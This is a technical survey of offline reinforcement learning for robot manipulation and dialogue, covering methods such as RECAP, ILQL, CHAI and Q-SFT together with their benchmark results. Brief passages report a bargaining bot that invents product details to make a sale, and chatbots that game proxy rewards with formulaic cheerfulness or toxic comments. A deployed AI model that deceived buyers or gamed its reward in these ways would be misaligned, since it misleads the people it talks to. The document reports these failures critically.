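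The policy extraction method also mattered. Amin and colleagues used the same robot data to train policies for T-shirts and shorts with advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO directly raises the probability of actions with positive advantages while limiting how far each update can move the policy. AWR and PPO both struggled to improve on the policy fine-tuned with demonstrations, while RECAP had by far the highest throughput. AWR succeeded reasonably often but produced slow policies. PPO was stable only with a tight limit on policy changes, and it didn't perform well under that limit.

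New data alone therefore do not explain RECAP's gains. Amin and colleagues argue that weighting methods such as AWR discard much of the data in practice, while conditioning uses all of it. But the comparison covers only one task, and AWR and PPO started from the ordinary $\pi_{0.6}$, without RECAP's offline pretraining. PPO also normally relies on fresh data from the current policy. Amin and colleagues did not test plain cloning on the successful new episodes, which would have been a simpler comparison.

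Another experiment tested whether RECAP could remove a specific fault. Each episode began with a T-shirt in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it incorrectly, and only a fold with the collar centered and facing up counted as a success. After two rounds of 600 episodes, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned from its own attempts.

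The system still needs people to judge episodes, correct mistakes and reset the scene. It also explores little, since new behavior comes only from random variation in the policy and the operators' corrections.

### Changing the label

Later studies question both the yes-or-no label and the value function behind it. Wang and colleagues argue that methods like RECAP lose information in two places. First, when the difference between two value estimates is close to the cut-off, small errors in the estimates can flip the label. Second, the label passes through the language part of the model as text and may have little effect on the robot's movement.

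Their method, ALIGN, trains a classifier to predict the label directly from two images taken 50 frames apart. The classifier learns from pairs of frames in ordinary demonstrations, where a pair counts as positive if the second frame comes more than 30 frames after the first. If a robot fumbles for 50 frames, the two images will show less than 30 frames' worth of progress, so the classifier should label the pair negative. ALIGN also feeds the label into every layer of the network that generates movements.

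Wang and colleagues tested two real robots, one stacking bowls and the other hanging a key on a hook. They had 100 ordinary demonstrations of each task and another 100 with deliberate mistakes and retries. The table gives the number of successes in 30 trials.

| Training method | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning of the 100 ordinary episodes | 14 | 2 |
| Cloning of all 200 episodes | 15 | 1 |
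| Labels computed as in RECAP | 15 | 8 |
| Labels from ALIGN's classifier, given as text | 21 | 12 |
| Labels from ALIGN's classifier, fed into every layer | 27 | 17 |

On the bowl task, labels computed as in RECAP did no better than cloning the same 200 episodes, but they helped on the key task, where cloning almost always failed. Both of ALIGN's changes seem to help, though with 30 trials per policy, differences of a few successes may be due to chance. The experiment also tested only how RECAP makes and uses labels, without its large-scale offline pretraining or its rounds of new data. ALIGN's classifier judges progress only on tasks for which it has demonstrations, and its labels do not distinguish a good action from an excellent one.

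### Judging the current policy

Another objection is that RECAP's value function, like AWR's, describes the behavior of whoever produced the log, including people and outdated policies. If earlier policies usually failed after dropping a sleeve, the value function will still give a dropped sleeve too low a value once the current policy has learned to pick it up again. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function for the current policy could in principle do better, but they found their simpler estimate very reliable.

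*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made that change. Like AWAC, it trains a Q-function for the current policy and then uses advantage-weighted imitation. It evaluates 50 commands as a single unit, which shortens the chain of backups, and uses the lowest of several value estimates to guard against overestimation.

Yang and colleagues trained real robots in rounds to pack phones, fold laundry, sort products and assemble phones. A person took over when a robot failed or was about to do something unsafe. Their method, ALOE, had a higher final success rate than both AWR and cloning of the successful episodes on all four tasks, with 60 trials per task. They compared it with RECAP only on phone assembly, where it also did better.

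ALOE extracts its policy by weighting, which did worse than conditioning in the T-shirt experiment. Weighting can therefore work well on a large robot model if the value estimates are good enough. The comparison on phone assembly can't show how much the value estimates contributed, because ALOE and RECAP also extract their policies differently.

### Improving without new trials

In *OGPO*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve vision-language-action models using only existing recordings. Their method divides each episode into stages wherever the gripper opens or closes. It counts every stage of a successful episode as complete, and uses a vision-language model to classify each stage of a failed episode as complete or incomplete. It then rewards progress through completed stages and gives a penalty at the end of incomplete ones. The robot can therefore still learn how to open a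 drawer from a failed attempt to put a bowl in it.

OGPO combines advantage-weighted imitation with ordinary cloning of successful demonstrations. It outperformed supervised fine-tuning on simulated robot tasks, including tests in which the researchers disturbed the robot partway through, for example by forcing its gripper open. These results suggest that VLAs can benefit from offline reinforcement learning without new trials, but Gao and colleagues did not test the method on real robots.

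If some live trials are possible, a laboratory must choose between using them to compare policies and using them to improve one. Bozkurt and colleagues found that further training can make a policy worse, and that results can differ greatly between runs with the same algorithm and settings. Their method starts with several policies trained offline. After each round of live training, it fits a line to the policy's recent scores to forecast the next one, and adds a margin for uncertainty. It then trains the policy with the highest total. In simulated robot tasks, this worked better than committing to one policy from the start or dividing the trials equally among them.

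## How was it first applied to dialogue?

The first dialogue systems trained from logs only chose among a few prepared moves, such as confirming a caller's answer. From 2019, researchers applied offline reinforcement learning to neural networks that write their own replies. These chatbots improved on measures that a program can calculate, such as the price of a sale. But in the best-documented tests, people preferred an ordinary language model, a network trained only to predict the next word of a text.

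### Conversation as a decision process

As in the parcel example, the state is the conversation so far, the action is what the system says next, and the other speaker is the environment. The reward depends on the purpose of the conversation. For a sales bot, it can be the price obtained; for a booking system, a fixed amount for each completed booking; and for a casual chatbot, a fixed amount each time the user laughs.

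The system can't see the user's goal directly, so *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats the task as partially observable and lets the policy act on the whole dialogue history. But histories almost never repeat word for word. The parcel example avoided this problem by treating "the clerk has the order number" as a single state. A network that reads raw text must learn to recognize that two chats have reached the same point before it can stitch them together.

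A designer also has to decide what counts as one action. The oldest choice is a *dialogue act*, such as asking for a date or confirming it. A small log of conversations can cover a short list of acts, but someone has to define the acts and write the sentences that express them, and the system can't say anything else.

The smallest action is a single *token*, a word or part of a word. A network can score a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens in one pass, so the maximum in Q-learning is easy to compute. But ten 20-token replies require 200 decisions, instead of 10 if each reply is one action, and values must pass backward through all of them. Most tokens are also untried in any given context, because the log usually contains only the one that came next.

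If each action is a whole reply, values pass through only ten decisions. But a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens can form about $10^{43}$ different ten-token replies, far too many to compare, so the program has to sample some candidates and pick one. Its reply can't be better than the best one it sampled.

Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *CHAI* that training a dialogue system live with people can be prohibitively slow and expensive. Many earlier projects used a simulated partner instead, but a policy can exploit the simulator's flaws and drift into unintelligible language. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) also wanted to avoid the risk that a chatbot learning live would pick up offensive language from users. Microsoft had taken down a chatbot within a day for this reason in 2016.

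### Phone systems trained from logs

The first systems to learn from logs were *dialogue managers*, which decide what a phone system does next. Other components recognize speech and supply the wording. In 2002, Satinder Singh, Diane Litman, Michael Kearns and Marilyn Walker described NJFun, a telephone service that recommended things to do in New Jersey. Its dialogue manager chose, for example, whether to ask an open or a narrow question and whether to confirm the caller's answer.

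NJFun made these choices at random during a few hundred training calls. The researchers summarized the state of the call at each moment with a few features, such as how confident the speech recognizer was. They estimated from the calls how often each choice led to each next state, and computed the best policy for the resulting Markov decision process. Callers completed their tasks more often with the new policy. Random choices gave the log good coverage, and callers could tolerate them because NJFun chose among reasonable things to say rather than among random words, which would have produced no useful data.

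In 2008, James Henderson, Oliver Lemon and Kallirroi Georgila worked with existing recordings of flight-booking calls, so they couldn't randomize the choices made in them. They combined reinforcement learning, to maximize the reward, with supervised learning, to keep the policy close to the recorded dialogues. Later offline methods rely on the same combination. In 2011, Olivier Pietquin and others trained dialogue managers with fitted Q-iteration, the approach Riedmiller had used to balance a pole.

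### Learning from users' reactions

Jaques and colleagues trained a network to write replies one token at a time. They began with more than 40 dialogue models trained on movie dialogue and Reddit conversations, put them on a website, and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. Users could vote for or against a reply, but they rarely did. The researchers therefore computed most of their rewards from the text:

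- positive sentiment in the user's messages, estimated by a network that predicts emojis, and a shift from negative to positive sentiment;
- the length of the conversation and the number of words the user typed;
- laughter, measured by counting the string "ha";
- similarity in meaning between the user's message and the bot's reply;
- questions from the bot, with 0.5 for a question word and another 0.5 for a question mark.

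Since none of this required new annotation, the same log could be used to train bots on many different rewards.

Their simplest bot, Batch Q, was trained with ordinary Q-learning, starting from a pretrained language model. It learned to ask a question in every reply and to use all 30 tokens it was allowed. Much of its output was barely English, such as "where did you say to me?"

The most effective remedy was a KL penalty that kept the policy close to the pretrained model, which serves as the *reference model*. Each token earns

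$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $p$ is the reference model's probability for the token and $c$ sets the weight of the reward. The average of the last two terms over the policy's own choices is the negative of the KL divergence.

Suppose the reference model gives one word a probability of 10% and another 0.01%. The penalty is about 2.3 for a policy that always chooses the common word and about 9.2 for one that always chooses the rare word. With $c = 2$, the setting in these experiments, the rare word is worth choosing only if its reward is at least about 13.8 higher. The penalty resembles the one in advantage-weighted regression, but it keeps the policy close to a model trained on much more text than the log contains. That model can therefore give an implausible word a low probability even if the log has few similar sentences.

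To reduce overestimation, Jaques and colleagues also ran the target network five times, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and used the lowest estimate. They replaced the maximum in the target with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a soft maximum that depends less on any single inflated value. In some experiments, they used a weighted average of several dialogue models as the reference.

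They compared these bots with DBCQ, a version of BCQ for discrete actions. DBCQ samples candidate tokens from the pretrained model and chooses the one with the highest Q-value. It does not include the pretrained model's probabilities in the Q-function.

### What the raters thought

In the first test, 90 paid online workers chatted with the bots and rated them. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the work with a larger log of 45,179 pairs and 80 new raters. In both tests, people rated quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy from 1 to 7 each, for a total of 5 to 35.

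| Bot | Total, first test | Total, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference language model, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| DBCQ | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Batch Q with the lowest of five estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| KL penalty, ordinary maximum | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| KL penalty, soft maximum | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| KL penalty, soft maximum, averaged reference | 14.44 | – |

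The KL penalty clearly helped, since the bots trained with it scored significantly higher as a group than Batch Q and DBCQ in both tests. But every bot in the table scored lower than the language model it started from, by a margin larger than the statistical uncertainty. The 2019 paper mentions only in a footnote that the quality ratings did not improve on this reference model, and Jaques and colleagues published its score of 18.59 a year later.

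In the second test, the bot with the KL penalty and the soft maximum drew more positive reactions from users than the reference model did, according to the measures used as rewards. But these measures were poor substitutes for what people value in a conversation. The bots had learned to be polite, supportive and cheerful, presumably because such replies had drawn friendly reactions in the log. One answered a greeting with "i'm so happy that you're not alone". The bot trained to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful.

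A kind remark can draw a kind answer even if the remark has little to do with the conversation. The bots also repeated themselves more than the reference model. The largest gap in the second test was in diversity, where the bots scored at most 2.65 with the KL penalty and the reference model scored 4.05. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the log was too small and that the bots had settled on the few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards in it.

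They also trained bots, each on a single reward. A bot rewarded only for avoiding repetition totaled 15.48 in the second test, too close to the reference model's 16.03 to say which was better. In the first test, a bot trained on users' sentiment scored 15.40, compared with 13.00 for one trained on votes, and the researchers concluded that reactions were a better signal than explicit feedback. The totals in the second test, 14.40 and 14.53, give little support for this.

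The bots also learned mainly to get a good reaction to the current reply, not to plan a conversation, because the training settings halved the value of future rewards at every token. A reward that came one ten-token reply later counted only about a thousandth as much. The project was not entirely offline either, since the researchers chose when to stop training and how to weight the rewards for the second test partly by chatting with the bots.

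### A language model proposes and a Q-function chooses

CHAI, a system built by Verma and colleagues, makes decisions one reply at a time. It plays the seller in CraigslistBargain, a dataset in which paid workers haggled over items from 6,682 real advertisements. The reward at the end of a negotiation is ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if one side rejects the deal. For example, a sale at 80% of the list price earns 8.

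The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the recorded negotiations. They replaced the prices in the text with a placeholder. They then trained a Q-function to score combinations of a reply and a price. To answer a buyer, CHAI takes these steps:

1. GPT-2 writes five candidate replies.
2. The program draws five candidate prices.
3. The Q-function scores all 25 combinations.
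4. The program picks one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(Q)$.

Always picking the highest score made the replies too uniform.

The training target similarly takes the maximum over GPT-2's proposals instead of over every possible string, much as BCQ does with generated robot actions. The proposed prices are between 70% and 100% of the previous offer. One variant adds the penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL), and another trains a network to propose prices, with a KL penalty for straying from the prices in the data.

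Verma and colleagues tested the sellers in 200 negotiations with each of five simulated buyers. The table gives averages over the buyers and counts a rejected deal as zero revenue. The dialogue-act system (He He and others, 2018) chooses a type of move and then retrieves a matching sentence. The end-to-end agent (Mike Lewis and others, 2017) is trained with reinforcement learning to write its own text.

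| Seller | Deals accepted | Revenue as a share of list price |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, proposals only | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI with CQL's penalty | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI with the price network | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Dialogue-act system, best version | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| End-to-end agent | 78.1% | 0.28 |

CHAI roughly tripled GPT-2's revenue by choosing among its replies. The best dialogue-act system earned as much as CHAI, but it needed hand-designed acts and rules for this task. The three versions of CHAI performed similarly, which suggests that choosing only among GPT-2's replies already kept the Q-function away from most unfamiliar actions.

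DBCQ has a similar design, but its users rated it very poorly. One likely reason is that its Q-function selects individual tokens, so it can damage a sentence at every token. In CHAI, GPT-2 writes each candidate reply in full, so a bad Q-value can select the wrong reply but can't make it incoherent. CHAI also had a stronger language model and a much clearer reward, so comparing the two projects doesn't show how much of the difference came from selecting whole replies.

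All five simulated buyers came from the 2018 system or were variations on it, and real people may bargain differently. So Verma and colleagues also asked 16 people to negotiate twice with each of three sellers and rate the conversations on 5-point scales. CHAI scored 3.47 for human-likeness, compared with 2.50 for GPT-2 alone and 2.13 for a dialogue-act system. Its fluency was similar to GPT-2's. But participants didn't rate the best version of the dialogue-act system. They rated one trained only to maximize the price, which had averaged just 0.42 in the simulations. The ratings also don't show whether CHAI got better prices from people.

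A reward based only on the sale does not train the seller to be truthful. In one sample conversation, CHAI tells the buyer that a phone comes with a charger and is only a month old, but neither detail is in the advertisement. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding other goals to the reward. CHAI is also designed for price negotiation, so it would need changes to handle other tasks.

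### Rewriting the log

In booking tasks, many recorded conversations fail because the clerk gives the wrong information or forgets a request. Filtered cloning would discard these conversations, but *GPT-Critic* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2022) tries to repair them.

They fine-tune a small version of GPT-2 on the log and train a Q-function, the "critic" in the name, on the recorded replies. The training targets use the next recorded reply, so training the critic never requires the value of an untried reply. For each point in a recorded conversation, GPT-2 then generates five candidate replies, and the critic picks the one with the highest estimated value. The chosen replies replace the recorded ones, the language model learns to imitate the revised log, and the cycle repeats.

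The method only pushes the model toward replies it would have written anyway, so the model is much less likely to drift into gibberish. If the critic's values are exact, choosing the best of several samples can't make the policy worse on average. But a real critic makes errors, and choosing the highest of five scores favors replies it overrates.

Another weakness of the revised conversations is that the user's next message stays as it was in the log, even if the clerk's reply has changed. If the clerk originally suggested a hotel in the north and the new reply suggests one in the south, the user may still ask about the northern hotel.

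*GPT-Critic* reports better results than previous systems on MultiWOZ, a collection of human conversations about hotels, restaurants and other travel topics, and on ConvLab, which uses a simulated user. The official code includes a Decision Transformer and weighted cloning for comparison, so the comparisons covered simpler offline methods as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Finer rewards and simpler training

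Feng and colleagues argue that these systems receive too little feedback. A reward for completing a booking arrives at the end and does not show which of the clerk's replies helped. They therefore train a reward model to score every turn. If an automatic test ranks three conversations from best to worst, their total turn scores should put them in the same order.

They then set the discount factor to zero, so training the policy uses only the learned reward for the next reply. In their experiments, a separate Q-function had made training less stable and took more compute. To keep the replies close to the logged ones, they add behavior cloning weighted by the learned reward. The results on MultiWOZ were competitive with other systems. Because training no longer counts future rewards, the method depends on the reward model giving high rewards to replies that will be useful later.

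CALM, which Charlie Snell and others published in 2022, instead changes the task attached to a recorded flight-booking conversation to fit what happened. A conversation that ended with the wrong flight can become a correct example for a task in which that flight was the right one. The language model can then learn from it by imitation, much as the goal-conditioned policies of Emmons and colleagues learned from robots that had missed their intended goals.

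Richard Yuanzhe Pang and He He took an even simpler approach in GOLD, which they tested on tasks such as summarization and translation. GOLD treats human-written texts as demonstrations and gives more weight to tokens to which the current model already assigns a high probability. Unusual phrasing in the data therefore has less influence than it would in ordinary fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning, called *teacher forcing*, trains a model to predict each token of a recorded reply from the recorded tokens before it. This is behavior cloning applied to text. It penalizes "Of course, happy to help" if the recorded reply is "Sure, I can do that", although either would do. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) instead rewards a reply for being close in meaning to the recorded one. It compares teacher forcing with three alternatives: fine-tuning on the highest-scoring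 replies, a Decision Transformer, and implicit language Q-learning, an adaptation of IQL to text.

The offline methods clearly outperformed teacher forcing across several datasets and models, without unstable training or a much larger training budget. One of these methods was filtered fine-tuning, so the result does not show that dialogue needs Q-learning. The reward measured how closely a reply resembled a human's, so a model could improve on it without its conversations becoming more likely to end in a sale or a booking.

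### Judging a conversation without having it

Evaluation has the same bottleneck as training. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, observe that tests with live people are usually too expensive to run at scale. Researchers therefore often use automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a reply shares with a recorded one. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that BLEU agrees poorly with human judgment.

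The success rate on recorded conversations has a different flaw. A program gives the system a recorded history, scores its reply, and moves on to the next recorded user message even if that message doesn't fit the reply. A system can therefore get credit for a conversation that no real user would have continued that way.

Simulated users respond to what the system says, but a high score may mean only that the policy suits the simulator. Jiang and colleagues propose off-policy evaluation from existing conversations instead. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* trains a Q-function to score systems of any kind, and reports that the scores correlated strongly with human judgments in a live trial. Like other off-policy estimates, such scores are less reliable for systems that differ greatly from those in the logged conversations.

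Tests with people avoid these problems, but the early ones were small. In the CHAI study, each average came from 32 conversations, and in the second test by Jaques and colleagues, each came from about 40 ratings. That is enough to show that a bot is much worse than a language model, but too few to separate similar methods reliably. Neither study followed users over a longer period, when they might have tired of constant cheerfulness.

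The language models were also small by later standards. The reference model in Jaques and colleagues' second test had 76.6 million parameters. In one of the CHAI negotiations, GPT-2 alone offered an apartment for $2,200 after the buyer had asked for $3,000. A more capable language model would probably avoid that mistake without reinforcement learning, so CHAI's large lead over GPT-2 alone is weak evidence of how much a Q-function would add to a stronger model.

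## Can a language model learn the value of each token from logged text?

A language model can learn useful token values from logged text, but most of the evidence comes from small models and simulated conversations. On tasks with realistic dialogue, simpler estimates that don't use Bellman backups have sometimes worked better.

CHAI scored whole replies, so a language model had to write several candidates at every training step. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) instead treats each token as an action, as Jaques and colleagues had done earlier. Its method, *implicit language Q-learning* (ILQL), adapts implicit Q-learning (IQL), so it computes its targets only from recorded tokens, without generating text during training.

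### Three networks

ILQL uses three transformers, which all start from the same pretrained model:

1. The first imitates all the logged text, good and bad, through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It supplies $\pi_\beta(a \mid h)$, the probability of token $a$ after the text $h$.
2. The second has small extra networks, called *heads*, attached to its output. Two heads separately estimate $Q$ for every token in the vocabulary, and another estimates $V$ for the text so far.
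3. The third is a copy of the second whose weights follow it slowly. The lower of its two Q-estimates is the target for $V$.

The second network trains with IQL's two losses, summed over every token of the logged text. Its input at every position is the whole history up to that point, because the last token alone contains very little information about the state of a conversation.

Snell and colleagues add the penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL), with a small weight $\alpha$, to lower the Q-values of tokens that did not come next in the logged text. Because the actions are tokens, this penalty is the same cross-entropy loss that language models already train on, so it takes no extra compute.

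### One decoding step

IQL normally trains its policy by weighted imitation. This was somewhat unstable with language models, probably because a few large weights dominated the updates. ILQL trains no policy at all and applies the weights when it generates text:

$$\log \pi(a \mid h) = \log \pi_\beta(a \mid h) + \beta\,\big(Q(h,a) - V(h)\big) + \text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. A larger $\beta$ moves the policy further from the data, because $\beta$ multiplies the advantage here instead of dividing it as in advantage-weighted regression.

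Suppose a clerk's reply about a missing parcel begins "We will", and only three tokens can follow. Take $V = 0.7$ and $\beta = 4$.

| Next token | $\pi_\beta$ | $Q$ | $\log \pi_\beta$ | $\beta(Q-V)$ | Sum | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| investigate | 0.70 | 0.5 | −0.36 | −0.8 | −1.16 | 0.33 |
| replace | 0.29 | 0.9 | −1.24 | +0.8 | −0.44 | 0.67 |
| purple | 0.01 | 0.1 | −4.61 | −2.4 | −7.01 | 0.001 |

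The policy now promises a replacement about two thirds of the time. Subtracting $V$ shifts all three sums equally, so it doesn't change the result. ILQL needs $V$ mainly for its training targets.

The third row shows how the penalty keeps the policy from choosing absurd tokens. A fine-tuned model gives even these tokens a little probability, and the Q-head has hardly any data on them. If the Q-head had given "purple" a value of 2.0, the sum would have been about 0.6, and the policy would have written "We will purple" 65% of the time. Removing the least likely tokens before sampling also helps, but Snell and colleagues found that the penalty needed less tuning.

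In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) cite this work as a warning that policies extracted from value heads are unstable. They give this as a reason for training their code models with policy gradients, which change the policy directly. But Snell and colleagues reported a narrower problem. Decoding from the Q-values alone required careful tuning of $\alpha$, and combining them with $\pi_\beta$ largely removed the difficulty.

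### "The movie was" and "The movie wasn't"

Some methods that use less compute also steer a language model with learned scores. They estimate the reward that usually follows a token in the data, then favor the token with the highest score. This is *single-step* learning, because it improves on the behavior policy only once. ILQL's backups repeat the improvement, so a token's value comes to reflect better choices later in the sentence.

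Snell and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews, where more positive text earns a higher reward. Good reviews tend to begin "The movie was" and bad ones "The movie wasn't", but the best ones also begin "The movie wasn't". Suppose, using invented numbers, that every review beginning "The movie was" earns 0.6. Of those beginning "The movie wasn't", 80% continue with "good" and earn 0, while 20% continue with "just good, it was a masterpiece" and earn 1.

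Single-step learning values "was" at 0.6 and "wasn't" at the average of 0.2, so it ranks "was" higher. A method that takes the best recorded continuation values "wasn't" at 1. ILQL's estimate depends on IQL's setting $\tau$, which controls how heavily $V$ weights the better recorded tokens. With $\tau = 0.9$, the value after "wasn't" is about 0.69, high enough to rank "wasn't" above "was", but with $\tau = 0.7$ it is only about 0.37.

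The researchers built the same trap into an artificial dataset for Wordle, a game that gives players six attempts to guess a hidden word. As expected, ILQL and single-step learning ranked the two routes in opposite orders. ILQL also did better than single-step learning on real games collected from Twitter, which were not designed to contain the trap.

### The first results

All of these networks started from the smallest version of GPT-2. In the main dialogue test, based on a dataset called Visual Dialogue, the policy asks questions about a hidden picture and a simulated partner answers them. After each turn, the policy loses 1 point if another network still can't identify the picture from the conversation. A second version of the reward also subtracts 2 points whenever the partner answers "yes" or "no". A third extends this penalty to other short answers, such as "I can't tell".

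| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Penalty for all short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step learning | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Fine-tuning on everything | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

ILQL did not outperform the other methods on the standard reward. The recorded questions were already close to optimal for that reward, and all four scores are within the margins of error. With the penalties, most of the recorded questions became bad examples, and the gap between ILQL and imitation grew. ILQL's lead over single-step learning is clearer in the last column than in the middle one, where the difference is 0.34 and each score has a margin of about 0.13.

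With the yes/no penalty, a Decision Transformer scored −6.70, a token-level version of CQL −7.32, and the method of Jaques and colleagues −10.05. A policy extracted from ILQL's values by weighted imitation scored −5.96, and its scores varied about six times as much between settings as the standard version's. CHAI did about as well as ILQL when well tuned, but took more than twice as long to reply.

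The other test used 4 million comments from Reddit. An automatic filter scored each generated reply 0 if harmless, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if toxic. ILQL and single-step learning both averaged 0.0, compared with −0.74 for fine-tuning on harmless comments only and −3.51 for fine-tuning on all the comments. They may have done better than fine-tuning on harmless comments because the value network also trains on the toxic ones, so it can learn which tokens to avoid.

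However, perfect scores from an automatic judge are weak evidence of good writing. Snell and colleagues also trained policies to attract upvotes. A classifier that predicts whether a comment will be popular gave these policies 9.83 or 10 out of 10, but the toxicity filter gave them −5.00, with no spread. They apparently learned to write moderately toxic comments every time, and the lack of spread suggests that they settled on a narrow range of replies. Programs did the judging in all of these tests, apart from a preliminary user study.

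ILQL took about twice as long to train as supervised fine-tuning. It needs three transformers in training and two in use.

### A harder set of tasks

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) compared ILQL with other methods on eight tasks, using versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Five of the tasks are text games, including mazes, Wordle and chess. In the other three, the policy talks to a second language model to play Twenty Questions, guess its partner's home city, or sell a car. Each task comes with a log for offline training and a simulator for testing.

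One of the rivals, *Monte Carlo returns*, was even simpler than ILQL. It uses no backups and trains a network to predict, at each token, the reward the recorded episode went on to earn. The predictions then steer a fine-tuned model, as in ILQL, so this is a form of single-step learning.

In the table, 0 is the lowest possible return, 50 is the average return in the log, and 100 is the highest possible return. The last column shows PPO, which could collect new data. In the maze and the navigation game, the text includes the agent's position.

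| Task | Cloning | Filtered cloning | Monte Carlo returns | ILQL | Online PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.2 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 |
| Text navigation | 53.7 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 |
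| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

ILQL nearly solved the maze, which requires stitching, and also scored highest in text navigation and Wordle. When the researchers removed the policy's position from the text, ILQL's maze score fell to 76.3, still well above the other methods' scores. In chess, no method learned much from the log.

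Monte Carlo returns did better than ILQL on all three dialogue tasks, and in Car Dealer ILQL also fell behind filtered cloning. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that backups are harder to scale when the language is more complex. The number of backups may matter too. A conversation of twenty short replies contains hundreds of tokens, and Park and colleagues later found that errors build up over long chains of backups in robot tasks. Monte Carlo returns give up repeated improvement but avoid this buildup because they don't rely on a chain of estimates.

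The "realistic" dialogue was synthetic. For the two guessing games, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 1,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, then used them to generate 100,000 more. GPT-4, given only a few examples in its prompt, outscored every trained policy on both games, with scores of 95.7 and 92.3. It may have had an advantage there because the data came from a related model. It did poorly at Wordle and scored 0 at chess. The benchmark's creators note that it is meant to compare training algorithms, not to measure how well a model talks to people.

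### Values as token probabilities

A pretrained model's most useful knowledge is which words are likely to follow a given text, but a new value head starts with random weights and uses only the model's internal features. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) attributes the poor results of Q-learning on large models to this mismatch and to the instability of regression toward moving targets. Its method, *Q-learning via supervised fine-tuning*, uses the model's ordinary token probabilities as value estimates.

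They assume that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. The model then trains on each logged token with a weight between 0 and 1, and the remaining weight is spread evenly over all the other tokens. If a token makes up a share $\pi_\beta$ of the log in some context and its weight is $w$, the model learns to give it a probability $p$ of about $w\,\pi_\beta$. The weight is a Bellman target:

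$$w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p(a' \mid s')}{\pi_\beta(a' \mid s')}$$

In the parcel reply, "replace" makes up 29% of the log and has a value of 0.9, so its learned probability $p$ is about $0.29 \times 0.9 = 0.26$. The next backup divides 0.26 by 0.29 and recovers 0.9. Hong and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, $p$ lies between $\pi_\beta Q^*$ and $Q^*$ for every token whose value is not negligible. This makes $p$ a cautious estimate of a token's value, particularly for rare tokens.

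To generate text, the method multiplies the probability from an ordinary fine-tuned model by $\exp(\beta p)$. Because the exponent contains $p$ instead of the ratio $p/\pi_\beta$, the rule can undervalue good tokens that are uncommon in the data. In the example, $p$ is 0.35 for "investigate" and 0.26 for "replace", so with $\beta = 4$ the policy would choose "investigate" 77% of the time, up from 70% in the log, even though its value is lower.

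The method still did well in the experiments. The language policies used GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters). For ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, Hong and colleagues used LLaVA-1.6, which also takes images as input. The ALFWorld row below averages the published success rates over six types of task. On WebShop, a simulated online store, they compared their method with an offline version of ArCHer, another value-based method, rather than with ILQL.

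| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Earlier value-based method | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.11 | 0.09 (ILQL) | 0.15 |
| Wordle | −3.81 | −2.08 (ILQL) | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | −17.3 | −14.2 (ILQL) | −13.1 |
| ALFWorld | 14% | 10% (ILQL) | 22% |
| WebShop | 0.55 | 0.57 (ArCHer) | 0.63 |

Pretrained weights seem to matter for Q-SFT. It started from random weights on Wordle and chess, which look nothing like ordinary text, and in Wordle it only matched ILQL. With a tenth of the Twenty Questions data, its lead over ILQL grew when the models were two and five times larger. On two simulated robot tasks, again without pretraining, it did about as well as Q-Transformer, a value-based method designed for robots.

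A much smaller trained model roughly matched a prompted GPT-4 with vision, which averaged about 21% on ALFWorld. But the logged attempts, made by a prompted GPT-3.5, had succeeded 34% of the time. That is higher than any of the averages, although the mix of tasks may have differed. The comparison on Twenty Questions also omitted Monte Carlo returns, which had beaten ILQL there.

Q-SFT removes the new heads but still requires extra networks. It trains an imitation model and a value model, keeps a slowly updated copy of the value model, and needs two models to generate text.

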